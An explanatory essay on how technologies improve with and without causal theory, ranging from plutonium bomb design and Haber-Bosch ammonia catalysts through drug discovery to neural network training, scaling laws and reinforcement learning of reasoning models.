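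Physicists relied even more on theory with plutonium. In 1939 and 1940, scientists in several countries worked out that an element heavier than uranium should be good bomb material, probably before anyone had made the element. By 1942 chemists had purified only two millionths of a gram of plutonium oxide. Los Alamos received its first spheres of enriched uranium metal in October 1944 and the larger ones in April 1945, so most of the design work had to rely on calculations from measured cross-sections. With modern data, the simple formula the laboratory used gives a critical mass of 55 kg for uranium-235, which is about 20 percent too high.

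The uranium bomb used on Hiroshima had never had a full-scale test, whereas the F-1 rocket engine needed about 3,200. But theory had not let the physicists foresee every problem. They had planned to fire two pieces of plutonium together in a gun, as in the uranium bomb, until they found that plutonium from reactors contained too much of a form that splits spontaneously. This form would have set off the reaction before the pieces were fully together. They had to develop a different design, which squeezed the plutonium with explosives, and they tested that design at full scale.

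### Ammonia, with a theory for the pressure and none for the catalyst

Plants need nitrogen, but most can't use the nitrogen in air, so chemists in the early 1900s wanted to turn it into ammonia for fertiliser. The reaction is

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

It runs in both directions and settles at a balance, or equilibrium, where ammonia breaks up as fast as it forms. Thermodynamics, which had come too late to help the Cornish engineers, tells chemists where that balance lies. If p stands for the pressure of each gas in the mixture, then at equilibrium

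p(NH₃)² / (p(N₂) × p(H₂)³) = K

and K depends only on temperature. The reaction gives off heat, which makes K larger at low temperatures. Pressure matters because four molecules of gas turn into two. As long as there is little ammonia in the mixture, its share rises in proportion to the total pressure. The approximate shares at equilibrium are:

| Temperature | Ammonia at 1 atmosphere | Ammonia at 200 atmospheres |
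|---|---|---|
| 300 °C | 2.2% | 63% |
| 500 °C | 0.13% | 18% |
| 700 °C | 0.02% | 4% |
| 1,000 °C | 0.004% | 0.9% |

The yield in the table is highest at 300 °C, but nitrogen molecules hardly react at low temperatures. A catalyst speeds up a reaction without being used up, but it speeds up both directions equally, so it cannot change any number in the table. A chemist who did not know this might have spent years testing catalysts at ordinary pressure and 700 °C, where even a perfect one would yield two parts of ammonia in ten thousand. Theory ruled out those experiments and left a fairly narrow region to search, with a pressure of about 200 atmospheres and a catalyst that worked well at about 500 °C.

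Fritz Haber, a chemist in Karlsruhe, had thought an industrial process practically impossible. In 1907 Walther Nernst used his new heat theorem to challenge Haber's measurements of the ammonia equilibrium. Haber and Robert Le Rossignol repeated them at 30 atmospheres the next year and confirmed Haber's values. Nernst's theory later gave the same answer, once he had better data on how ammonia absorbs heat. The high-pressure results changed Haber's mind. He saw that a plant could remove the ammonia and recycle the unused gas, so it didn't have to convert much on each pass. In 1909 he found that osmium was a good catalyst, but it was far too rare for industry.

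Alwin Mittasch led the search for a cheaper catalyst at the chemical company BASF. In late 1909 his team found that a Swedish iron ore worked much better than pure iron, and concluded that impurities in the ore were helping. They then added substances to iron, one or several at a time, and measured how much ammonia each mixture made. Accounts disagree about how many tests this took. A common figure is 6,500 tests of about 2,500 substances by 1912, while *Alwin Mittasch* gives 10,000 attempts, and others put the total at 20,000 by the early 1920s. The counts may differ partly because they end at different dates.

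Some chemical ideas guided the search. According to the encyclopedia entry *Mittasch, Alwin*, Mittasch suspected that the metal briefly combined with nitrogen to form a nitride, and he remembered from earlier work that certain oxides help nitrides to form. The best cheap catalyst was iron with small amounts of aluminium and potassium oxides, but at first nobody could say what the oxides did. Carl Bosch, who scaled up Haber's apparatus for industrial production, recalled in his Nobel lecture that the team could clarify this only after many years of study and with the help of recent theory (Bosch, 1932).

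Bosch also had to keep the reactors from bursting and, like Watt with his condenser, he arrived at the remedy by finding the cause. Steel tubes failed after about 80 hours, and under the microscope he saw that hydrogen had got into the steel and removed its carbon. He therefore lined the tubes with soft iron, which has almost no carbon to lose, and drilled holes in the outer steel to let the hydrogen out.

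BASF began industrial production of ammonia in 1913. The main steps of the reaction became clear only in the 1970s and 1980s, when Gerhard Ertl studied it on clean iron crystals. Nitrogen molecules slowly split into atoms on the iron surface, and hydrogen atoms then join them one at a time, more quickly. Mittasch had therefore been roughly right that nitrogen combines with the metal. Researchers were still studying the added oxides after Ertl received a Nobel Prize in 2007. The Fritz Haber Institute's *Behind the scenes of ammonia synthesis* (2025) reports that the oxides form cement-like material, which supports a porous form of iron with mobile potassium on its surface.

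Trial and error produced a lasting part of the process. Thousands of tests in the right region led to Mittasch's catalyst, and most ammonia plants still use one close to it. Chemists took more than sixty years to explain it and about eighty to bring a new kind to industry. The new catalyst, based on ruthenium, came out of work that BP began in the 1970s.

### Drugs with and without a known target

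The bomb and ammonia are single cases, and nobody can rerun them without the theory. Drug companies have looked for the same kind of product both with and without a theory, which allows a more direct comparison.

In *target-based* discovery, researchers choose a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that they think plays a part in a disease, then look for a compound that acts on it. In *phenotypic screening*, they test compounds on cells or animals and keep those that reduce some sign of the disease, without assuming how they work. Both methods are searches, but phenotypic screening scores compounds by their effect on the disease or a model of it, while target-based discovery scores them by their effect on a molecule chosen from a causal hypothesis.

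In 2011 David Swinney and Jason Anthony published a count of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved, focusing on *first-in-class* drugs, which work in a way that no earlier approved drug did. Among first-in-class small molecules, the kind of compound in most pills, 28 had come from phenotypic screening and 17 from known targets. This surprised many people, because the industry had concentrated on targets for years. Among "follower" drugs, which use a mechanism that an earlier drug has already proved, 83 had come from known targets and 30 from phenotypic screening.

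Three years later Jörg Eder and two colleagues at the drug company Novartis reported the opposite for first-in-class drugs:

| | Swinney and Anthony, 2011 | Eder and colleagues, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of approval | 1999–2008 | 1999–2013 |
| First-in-class drugs | 75 | 113 |
| Small molecules from a known target | 17 | 45 |
| Small molecules found without one | 28 | 32 |
| Antibodies and other biological drugs | 25, counted separately | 34, of which 33 counted as target-based |

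Eder's team put the target-based share at 70 percent, partly because it included biological drugs. The team also used a much narrower definition of phenotypic screening. Of the 32 small molecules found without a target, 25 came from a compound already known to have some effect. Nitisinone, for example, treats a rare inherited disease and belongs to a family of chemicals first developed as weedkillers. Only seven came from testing many compounds without such a clue.

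Neither definition explains why 45 of the small molecules were found with a target and only 32 without one. Eder and colleagues point to the five extra years, when many target-based projects reached the market, but the two teams must also have chosen or classified some of the earlier drugs differently. If they had agreed about those drugs, the extra years would have added only four small molecules found without a target, yet Eder's own examples include at least seven approved in those years.

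Both counts reflect research that began long before the drugs were approved. The median first-in-class drug in Eder's sample took 22 years from the first relevant publication to approval, and nearly all those found without a target originated before 1985, when the tools for working with targets were only beginning to appear. A bigger weakness is that the counts include only approved drugs. If companies started five target-based projects for every phenotypic one, equal numbers of approved drugs would mean that phenotypic projects succeeded five times as often.

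*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) included failed drug programmes as well as successful ones. It compared drug mechanisms with and without human genetic evidence linking the drug's target to the disease, for instance that people with a certain version of a gene get the disease more often. Mechanisms with this evidence were 2.6 times as likely to succeed. Only about one clinical programme in ten ends in approval, so this is a large advantage. The result suggests that better causal knowledge helps people choose targets, although the study does not compare target-based discovery with phenotypic screening.

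Other recent evidence is harder to interpret. *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?* (Sadri, 2023) traced the origins of all approved drugs and found that only 9.4 percent of small-molecule drugs came from target-based assays. Many of those approved drugs predate such assays, so the figure is weak evidence about which method works better now. *Chronological Analysis of First-in-Class Drugs Approved from 2011 to 2022* (Okuyama, 2023) found a shift from small molecules towards antibodies and nucleic-acid drugs. It did not classify the drugs by discovery method, but researchers usually design antibodies and nucleic-acid drugs for a known target, so the shift probably favours the target-based approach.

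It is much clearer that people can develop a useful drug without knowing how it works. The mechanism was unclear or unknown for nine of the 33 drugs that Eder's team classed as found without a target. *A Decade in a Systematic Review* puts the share of all approved drugs without a defined target at 7 to 18 percent. Lenalidomide, a modified form of thalidomide used to treat blood cancer, had sales of more than $12 billion in 2020. Researchers identified its target several years after its approval, according to *Phenotypic Drug Discovery* (Vincent, Nueda and colleagues, 2022).

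Many recent successes of phenotypic screening also depended on knowing something about the cause of the disease. Cystic fibrosis comes from faults in the CFTR gene, so researchers tested compounds on cells that carried versions of this gene and found the drug ivacaftor. The same screens turned up compounds that help the faulty protein fold and reach the cell surface, an effect the researchers had not expected. As with ammonia, researchers used a theory to decide where to search, then found what worked by testing.

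Even finding a drug's target may not explain how the drug works. Vincent and colleagues give the example of daclatasvir, a hepatitis C drug that came from a phenotypic screen. Its target is a viral protein called NS5A, but this doesn't explain how the drug can work with less than one molecule for every thousand molecules of the protein.

### Where science helps inventors most

Trial and error needs cheap trials and a test that measures the right thing. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation* describes how Thomas Edison tried about a thousand combinations of filament, vacuum, voltage and bulb shape, and timed how long each bulb stayed lit. Drug companies can also run huge numbers of cheap tests on cells in a dish, but the results are often a poor predictor of how patients will respond. The companies may not learn that a compound is useless until they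 run an expensive clinical trial.

Fleming and Sorenson (2004), in *Science as a map in technological search*, asked when scientific knowledge is most useful to inventors. They treated an invention as a combination of parts, and the fitness landscape as rugged where those parts interact strongly. In silicon, for instance, ten parts per billion of impurity can change the electrical resistance more than ten-thousandfold. They expected science to serve as a map of rugged landscapes, helping inventors find useful combinations more directly and avoid fruitless ones. It might also give inventors a reason to keep going after failures.

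They tested this on American patents. The patent office sorts each invention into subclasses, which they used as a rough list of its parts. If earlier inventors had readily combined a subclass with many others, they assumed its parts interacted weakly. They then checked whether each patent cited scientific literature, and measured its importance by the number of later patents that cited it. Patents that cited scientific literature tended to receive more citations chiefly when their parts interacted strongly.

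This fits the earlier cases. Mittasch's mixtures interacted in ways nobody could predict, but he could test them easily, whereas the Los Alamos physicists had strongly interacting parts and no easy way to test them. Still, the patent evidence is indirect. Inventors who cite science may be better trained or better funded, and citations measure influence on other inventors, not how well an invention works.

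The inkjet printer shows how a theory may arrive partway through a technology's development. Lord Kelvin published the basic idea in 1867, and IBM, Xerox and others later spent millions of dollars without producing a reliable machine. The ink, the tiny heaters that spray it and the electrical pulses all affected one another. MIT Sloan Management Review attributes Hewlett-Packard's success to an understanding of superheated liquids. But in its account, a technician named John Vaught made the first breakthrough, and his colleagues then read about the physics of how bubbles form and ran simulations. The science seems to have helped them turn a promising effect into a reliable product.

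### Mokyr's argument that unexplained techniques stall

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, has made the best-known argument that improvement without understanding eventually stops. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), he separates knowledge of how nature behaves from instructions for making or doing things. He calls the knowledge of nature that supports a technique its *epistemic base*. At one extreme, people know only that the technique works, like a cook who boils an egg for three minutes without knowing why that is the right time. According to Mokyr, people can use such a technique for centuries, but they will struggle to adapt it, fix it when it fails, or find other uses for it.

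Mokyr argues that economic growth lasted after the Industrial Revolution because theory and technology improved each other. Earlier societies had produced brilliant inventions, but each burst of progress died out because nobody knew enough about why the inventions worked. In eighteenth-century Europe, scholars and craftsmen began to exchange knowledge more freely. Better explanations led to better techniques, which gave scientists new instruments and new puzzles.

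Vaccination is a clear example. Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that infection with cowpox protects people from smallpox, but he did not know what caused either disease. Nobody produced a vaccine against another disease for more than eighty years. Louis Pasteur still had no good theory of immunity, but once he knew that particular microbes cause particular diseases and could grow and weaken those microbes in a laboratory, he made several vaccines within a few years.

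Canning fits this pattern only partly, because canners made the process faster before they understood it. Nicolas Appert, a French confectioner, published a method in 1810 for preserving food by sealing it in bottles and heating them in boiling water. People thought it worked by removing oxygen. In the 1860s canners learned to add calcium chloride to the water, which raised its boiling point and cut the cooking time from hours to less than an hour. But they could not tell how much heating made the food safe until the 1890s, when Samuel Prescott and William Underwood traced spoiled cans to bacteria that survived the heat and worked out how long and how hot to heat the cans.

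Individual examples can't establish a general rule, because a historian can choose only the techniques that stalled. In a broader study published in 2015, Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer compared French towns by how many people had subscribed to the *Encyclopédie*, an eighteenth-century work on science and the crafts. Towns with more subscribers grew faster once industrialisation began, but ordinary literacy did not predict faster growth. This fits Mokyr's argument, although towns with more subscribers may have differed in other ways.

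Critics reply that the most famous machines of the Industrial Revolution needed little science. Robert Allen argues that Britain invented them because its labour was expensive and its coal was cheap, so machines that saved labour by burning coal were worth developing there. He also studied the careers of 79 British inventors and found that links with scientists were common in some trades, such as steam engines, but rare in textiles. Mokyr himself later gave craftsmen a large role. With Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda, he found in 2023 that industry grew most in English counties that had started with low wages and plenty of mechanical skill, while literacy explained little.

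The Cornish engines are hard to reconcile with Mokyr's claim, since their duty more than doubled while the accepted theory of heat was wrong. The Illinois maize is even harder to reconcile, since it improved for a century without breeders knowing the genes involved. Mokyr can answer that an epistemic base includes much more than science, such as craftsmen's observations and measured regularities, so both *Lean's Engine Reporter* and the breeder's equation would qualify. But this broad definition makes his claim much weaker than the common assumption that improvement requires a causal model. It also makes the claim harder to test, because almost any technique that kept improving probably has some useful knowledge behind it.

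Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for identifying what sustained growth through technological progress requires. In his account, growth also depends on practical skill and a society's openness to change, so the prize does not settle how much knowledge any one technique needs. To test that, historians would have to rate the knowledge behind many techniques at a single date, without looking at what happened next, and then see which ones went on improving.

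## How neural networks are improved by training, scale and experiment

Neural networks have an uneven epistemic base, to use Mokyr's term. Their builders know exactly what happens at each step of training, because they wrote the training program, but they usually can't explain how a finished network arrives at its answers. The networks have still improved greatly as builders made them larger, gave them more text to learn from, and kept whichever changes to the method seemed to help.

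### One step of training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called *parameters*. A language model, for example, turns text into numbers, uses its parameters to multiply and add them through many layers, and produces a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word). The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless.

The score in training is the *loss*, which is lower when the output is better. A language model's loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a lot of text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6.

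A network with only two parameters, w and b, is enough to show how training lowers the loss. It takes in a number x and predicts w × x + b. Suppose both parameters start at 1, and the right answer for x = 2 is 7. The network predicts 3. If the loss is the square of the error, it is (3 − 7)² = 16. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for each parameter, −16 for w and −8 for b. Raising either one would therefore lower the loss, and a small rise in w would lower it twice as fast. These two slopes make up the *gradient*. The training program then applies the update rule

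new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

where η, the *learning rate*, sets the size of the step. With η = 0.05, w rises by 0.8 to 1.8 and b rises by 0.4 to 1.4. The network now predicts 5, and the loss has fallen from 16 to 4.

The slopes are a good guide only near the current settings. With η = 0.2, the same gradient would take w to 4.2 and b to 2.6, so the prediction would be 11 and the loss would be 16 again. With a higher learning rate, the loss would grow at every step.

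The same rule applies to a large network, but with billions of slopes. The program averages each slope over a batch of examples before each step. It finds the slopes by backpropagation, which starts from the error and works back through the layers, calculating each slope from those it already has. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, notes that for a calculation of this kind, finding every slope takes at most four times as much computation as doing the calculation once, however many parameters it has.

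### Why this is not blind search

Someone turning the dials of the sealed water pump learns from the gauge only whether the last turn helped. Natural selection likewise depends only on whether a mutation helped. A gradient gives more information, because it shows how a small change to each of a network's parameters would affect its error, as if one gauge reading showed the effect of turning each dial slightly.

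Nesterov analysed a method that doesn't use the gradient. A program nudges all the parameters in a random direction, measures how much the loss changes, and moves the parameters along that direction in proportion to the change. This method needs at most *n* times as many steps as gradient descent, where *n* is the number of parameters (Nesterov and Spokoiny, 2015, *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*). It needs more steps because, as Fisher found for mutations, a random direction is almost at right angles to the best one. The progress from a step of well-chosen size depends on the square of the slope in that direction, and for a random direction this square averages only 1/*n* of its value in the steepest direction.

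The difference hardly matters for the network with two parameters. For a network with a billion, computing a single gradient takes about as much computation as evaluating the network four times, while matching the progress of one gradient step with random nudges could take a billion steps of two evaluations each. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Nesterov's work, describes a newer proof that, at moderate accuracy, any method that sees only scores must be slower than the best gradient methods by a factor of *n*, however cleverly it guesses.

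These theorems cover smooth convex problems, in which the loss is shaped like a bowl with no false valleys. Neural networks don't satisfy that condition, and some recent experiments with random nudges have worked far better than the theorems' worst case. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) took language models already trained by gradient descent and improved them at Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. At each step they made 30 randomly altered copies of a model, scored each copy, and moved the model's parameters towards those of the better copies. A model with 3 billion parameters went from solving 10.0 percent of the puzzles to solving 60.5 percent, while the best of the standard methods they tried on it reached 32.5 percent.

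Thirty trials is remarkably few for 3 billion parameters, but the network had already been through most of its training before the nudging started. Near a trained network, the loss may depend strongly on only a few combinations of parameters, which would make the effective *n* much smaller than the number of parameters. Starting from random parameters is harder. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model from scratch this way, with up to 1,048,576 altered copies per step. The model needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of text, against 3.58 for a network trained with gradients. The two networks had different designs, so the comparison was not a fair one, and both did much worse than large language models, which need less than one bit per byte.

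Gradient descent is still a local method. It moves downhill from its current position, so it could settle in a poor valley, the equivalent of a local optimum on Wright's landscape. In practice this seems to be a smaller problem than researchers once feared. Researchers often suggest that traps are rare in networks with huge numbers of parameters, because a point is a trap only if the loss rises in every direction. If so, gradient descent benefits from the same extra dimensions that make blind search impractical.

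All this knowledge is about the training process. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon and colleagues point out that nothing in this process is hidden, since researchers know the network's design, the data, the loss and the update rule, and can record every parameter at every step. They say the process is hard to understand because so many parts interact.

Unlike the Illinois breeders, who could not see any genes, a network's builders can inspect every parameter, but they still don't know what most of them do. They can calculate how a tiny change to any one parameter would affect the loss, but this doesn't tell them which parameters work together to translate French or add up a bill. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, who try to take trained networks apart, have identified some of these internal mechanisms, but Simon and colleagues describe the field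 as still largely qualitative. The builders therefore have a causal model of a single training step, but only parts of one for the network that millions of steps produce.

### Predicting the loss of a larger network

Training a large language model can cost many millions of dollars, so builders usually get one attempt at each size. They want to know beforehand how good the model will be and how to divide their budget between a larger network and more text.

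*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple formulas could predict a language model's loss. The loss fell as a power law as the network, the data or the computing power grew, and some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Details such as the network's width or depth made little difference within a wide range. Researchers call such a regularity a *scaling law*. Like the breeder's equation, it is an empirical law that people can use to make useful forecasts without knowing its cause.

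Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI also concluded that someone with ten times as much computing power should make the network 5.5 times as large but give it only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both learned from 300 billion tokens.

Two years later, DeepMind's researchers found that the advice was wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 networks with different combinations of size and data. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine budgets of computing power and trained networks of several sizes on each. A network that was too small couldn't make full use of the text, and one that was too large used up the budget before it had seen enough text. For each budget, the loss was therefore lowest at an intermediate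 size. As the budget grew, the best size and the best amount of text grew at almost the same rate. A hundred times the computing power called for about ten times the parameters and ten times the text, whereas the old advice would have been 30 times the parameters and about three times the text.

They also fitted a formula to all their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because the next word can't always be guessed. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is that from limited training data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

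The budget enters through another simple formula. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, two to make the prediction and four to find the gradient, so the total is about 6ND. Gopher's budget would also pay for a network a quarter of the size with more than four times the text. The team trained this network, called it Chinchilla, and compared the two:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
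|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens, D | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss, E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Loss according to the formula | 1.99 | 1.94 |

The smaller network's size raises its loss a little, but the extra text lowers it much more. A fall in loss from 1.99 to 1.94 means that the typical probability the network gives to the right token rises from about 13.6 to 14.4 percent. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla outperformed Gopher across a wide range of tests. It averaged 67.5 percent on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, more than 7 points higher than Gopher.

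Hoffmann and colleagues traced the earlier mistake partly to the learning rate. Developers normally lower it gradually during training, which reduces the loss. Kaplan's team used the same schedule, designed for 130 billion tokens, for all their networks, and used the loss at earlier points to estimate the results of training on less text. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were worse than they would have been in a shorter run with a schedule to match. Most of Kaplan's networks were also much smaller than Hoffmann's, and the trend bends slightly as networks grow.

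The episode resembles the maize forecasts, in which extending a trend line usually failed. For about two years, leading laboratories built networks that were too large for their training data because nobody had thought to vary one setting. Researchers corrected the mistake by measuring more carefully, and they didn't need a theory of why the power laws hold.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that Hoffmann's team had misestimated some constants in the formula. Its own estimates roughly halve the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla but make α and β more nearly equal, which supports the advice to increase size and data together. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results also hold under different ways of counting a network's parameters.

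### What scaling laws predict now, and what they leave out

Forecasts have become very accurate under controlled conditions. Marin, an open project that trains language models, published a forecast of the final loss before starting the largest run in its Delphi series, which trained a network of 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the forecast was within 0.2 percent of the actual loss and relied on experiments that used a three-hundredth of the computing power. Marin then uses the relationship between loss and test results to forecast scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

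The formula also shows how quickly returns diminish. With Hoffmann's constants, halving the extra loss from limited model size takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving the extra loss from limited data takes about twelve times as much text. Doing both would take roughly 90 times the computing power.

Forecasting a network's loss is not enough to predict which abilities it will have, and some abilities improve faster with scale than others. Chinchilla's formula also assumes that no training text is repeated. It implies that a larger network always does better, even with very little text, but in practice a very large network can memorise a small collection and do worse on new text. The best balance between network size and amount of data also depends on the quality of the text.

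The formula also leaves out the cost of using the network after training. Hoffmann's results imply training on about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that builders often deliberately use far more, because a small network trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run than an equally good large one. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

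The cause of these power laws remains unknown. Researchers have proposed several explanations, many of which attribute the laws to patterns in the data, but Simon and colleagues report that none can reliably predict the exponents α and β for a realistic network before they are measured.

### Better reasoning from right and wrong answers

Builders can reward a network for solving problems as well as for predicting text. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model that became much better at mathematics and programming without training on a curated set of worked solutions. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network of 671 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. DeepSeek then gave it problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for getting them right. A second reward, with the same weight, encouraged it to write its reasoning in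 a marked section before the answer, but DeepSeek did not specify what good reasoning looked like.

A right or wrong answer has no slope, so the program can't use the gradient in the usual way. But it can calculate how each parameter affects the probability of every token the network wrote. Suppose the network writes 16 answers to a problem and four are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer is 1.73 standard deviations above the average, and each wrong one is 0.58 below it. The program adjusts all the parameters to make the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these distances from the average.

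This method combines trial and selection, as in a blind search, with gradient descent, which calculates slopes with little computation. Like any search, it needs some success to begin with. If all 16 answers are wrong, every answer's score equals the average and the network learns nothing, just as Simon's burglar learns nothing from a safe that doesn't click. R1-Zero's starting network already solved 15.6 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and by the end of training it solved 71.0 percent.

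The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the network increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. DeepSeek's researchers had not programmed this behaviour, and presented it as something the network had discovered. But Zichen Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that the network sometimes reconsidered its work even before reward training began. They also found a flaw in the training formula, which divided the penalty for a wrong answer by its length, so that long wrong answers were penalised less per token than short ones. This flaw may have caused some of the growth in length.

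In the same year, Yang Yue and colleagues compared other models before and after similar training. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but with enough tries the original models solved as many problems or more. This suggests that rewards mainly made successful lines of reasoning more common, as selection in Illinois did with rare useful genes. The starting network's training text presumably also included many worked solutions. DeepSeek still achieved a large practical gain using a score, without an account of how the network reasons. R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages, so the company added some worked examples when training R1, the version meant for general use.

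### How researchers find better methods

Researchers, not the update rule, decide how many layers a network should have and what each layer should calculate. They do this mostly by trying a change and comparing the results, and programs have begun to do some of this too. Researchers often have an explanation for why their change helps, but the change can succeed even if the explanation is wrong.

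Batch normalization is the best-known case. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced it in 2015 for networks that recognise images. It rescales the numbers passing between layers so that, over each batch of examples, they have an average of zero and a standard spread. One network trained this way reached the same accuracy as before in a fourteenth of the training steps. Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the improvement to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", the changes in earlier layers that each layer normally has to keep adjusting to. Both the method and this explanation spread quickly. In his alchemy speech, Rahimi used the explanation as an example of a claim that everyone repeated although nobody had established it.

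In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and three colleagues at MIT tested the explanation. They took a network with batch normalization and added random noise after each normalizing layer, changing the noise's average and spread at every step. This made the inputs to later layers shift more than in an ordinary network without batch normalization. If the original explanation were right, the benefit should have disappeared, but the network trained almost as well as before. Santurkar's team argued that batch normalization makes the loss change more smoothly, so the gradient stays reliable over a longer step and builders can use a higher learning rate. Their measurements support this, although it is not a full account. Simon and colleagues list normalizing layers among the features that solvable models of learning have yet to capture.

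The mistaken explanation did little harm to image recognition, because anyone could check that the method worked. It is harder to check whether a change that helps one network will help others. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested this for the transformer, the design behind most language models. Researchers had published many modifications to it, each with evidence of an improvement. Narang's team tried dozens of them in the same program and on the same tasks, and most made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mostly small changes or had been developed in that program.

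One of the successful changes was a new way for layers to transform their numbers, which Noam Shazeer of Google had tested in 2020. He offered no explanation for its success and attributed it to "divine benevolence". Many builders of language models have since adopted versions of it.

Narang's team kept the training settings fixed, so some of the modifications might have worked with settings tuned for them. The team replied that a useful change shouldn't need special treatment, and that with so many candidates, a few should have suited the fixed settings by chance. Their argument is reasonable if the goal is to find changes that are easy to adopt, but the experiment is weaker evidence of what each design could achieve at its best.

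A later study of *optimizers* shows how much their settings can matter. An optimizer is the part of the training program that turns the gradient into a step, and the standard one, AdamW, adjusts the step for each parameter according to its recent slopes. Inventors of alternatives had claimed that theirs trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In 2025 Kaiyue Wen, David Hall, Tengyu Ma and Percy Liang of Stanford compared ten optimizers on networks with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer carefully, changing one setting at a time, much as Smeaton had done with his model engine.

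Most of the claimed advantage disappeared. The best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest networks but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. Earlier comparisons had often used poor settings for AdamW. For one small network, correcting the learning rate in a popular recipe doubled training speed. The Stanford team also found that comparing optimizers partway through training could rank them wrongly, because the learning rate had not yet come down. Kaplan's team had made a similar mistake five years earlier.

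Better optimizers are still useful. Cutting a training bill from $11,000 to $10,000 is worthwhile, and far more so if the bill is in the millions. But someone who had believed the published figures would have expected much larger savings than the study found. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a version of Muon, one of the faster optimizers, to train a network with a trillion parameters. Simon and colleagues say that it is still fundamentally unclear why some optimizers work better than others.

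A builder who wants only a better network can accept a gain without explaining it. But when someone combines several changes, some may help while others do harm, and a single test score can't separate their effects. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Position* that this makes gains hard to attribute and findings hard to build on. He proposes that researchers start with a claim about how something works, derive a pattern that should appear if the claim is true, and design a small experiment to look for it. Santurkar's noisy network was an experiment of this kind. It ruled out an explanation for why batch normalization works, which thousands of successful uses of the method had not done, even though it set no record for accuracy.

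### Settings that theory can calculate

Theory's clearest practical contribution has been to tuning. The best learning rate for a small network is usually too high for a wide one, and builders can't afford to train a very large network many times to find the right value. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues developed a method for adjusting the learning rate in advance, called *maximal update parametrization*, or μP.

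A unit in one layer adds up signals from *n* units in the layer before. At first the parameters are random, so the positive and negative contributions partly cancel, and the total grows only as the square root of *n*. A training step changes all *n* parameters in a coordinated way, so their effects add up without cancelling and grow in proportion to *n*. If someone makes the layers 32 times as wide and keeps the same learning rate, each step with an optimizer like AdamW will therefore change the unit's total by about 32 times as much. Dividing the learning rate for those parameters by 32 brings the change back to its original size.

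The method gives similar rules for the other layers and for the size of the initial random numbers. Yang and Hu derived them by studying what happens to a network as its width approaches infinity. Under some rules, the network's internal features hardly change during training, even though its output does. Most tasks require these features to change, and μP lets them change as much as they can without the calculation becoming unstable.

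In 2022 Yang's team used the method to tune a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. They searched for good settings on a network with only 40 million parameters, then transferred them to the larger one. The tuned model performed better than the published model of the same size, and the search took only 7 percent as much compute as the final training run. Durand similarly tested three-foot propellers and used dimensionless numbers to choose a nine-foot one. Both methods replace large trials with small ones and use theory to convert the results.

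As with the propellers, the theory behind μP is not exact. It describes infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain why settings transfer so well between networks of ordinary width. Careful builders still check μP at several sizes, just as Durand had to check his propellers in flight.

Theory has also explained part of a strange pattern in gradient descent. In the network with two parameters, the curvature of the loss (how fast its slope changes) is 10 in the steepest direction. The highest safe learning rate is 2 divided by the curvature, or 0.2, which is why the loss at that rate returned to exactly 16. In a real network the curvature changes during training. When researchers calculated the gradient from all the training data at once, the curvature rose until it reached 2 divided by the learning rate, then stayed near that value. The loss kept falling over the long run, even though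 training should become unstable at that curvature.

Later work showed how this is possible. Repeatedly overshooting from one side of a steep valley to the other also pushes the network towards places where the valley is wider. Equations based on this effect closely predict the path of the parameters. Researchers still can't explain why the curvature rises in the first place in realistic networks, and the account is incomplete for the small batches used in most practical training.

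### The case for a theory of deep learning

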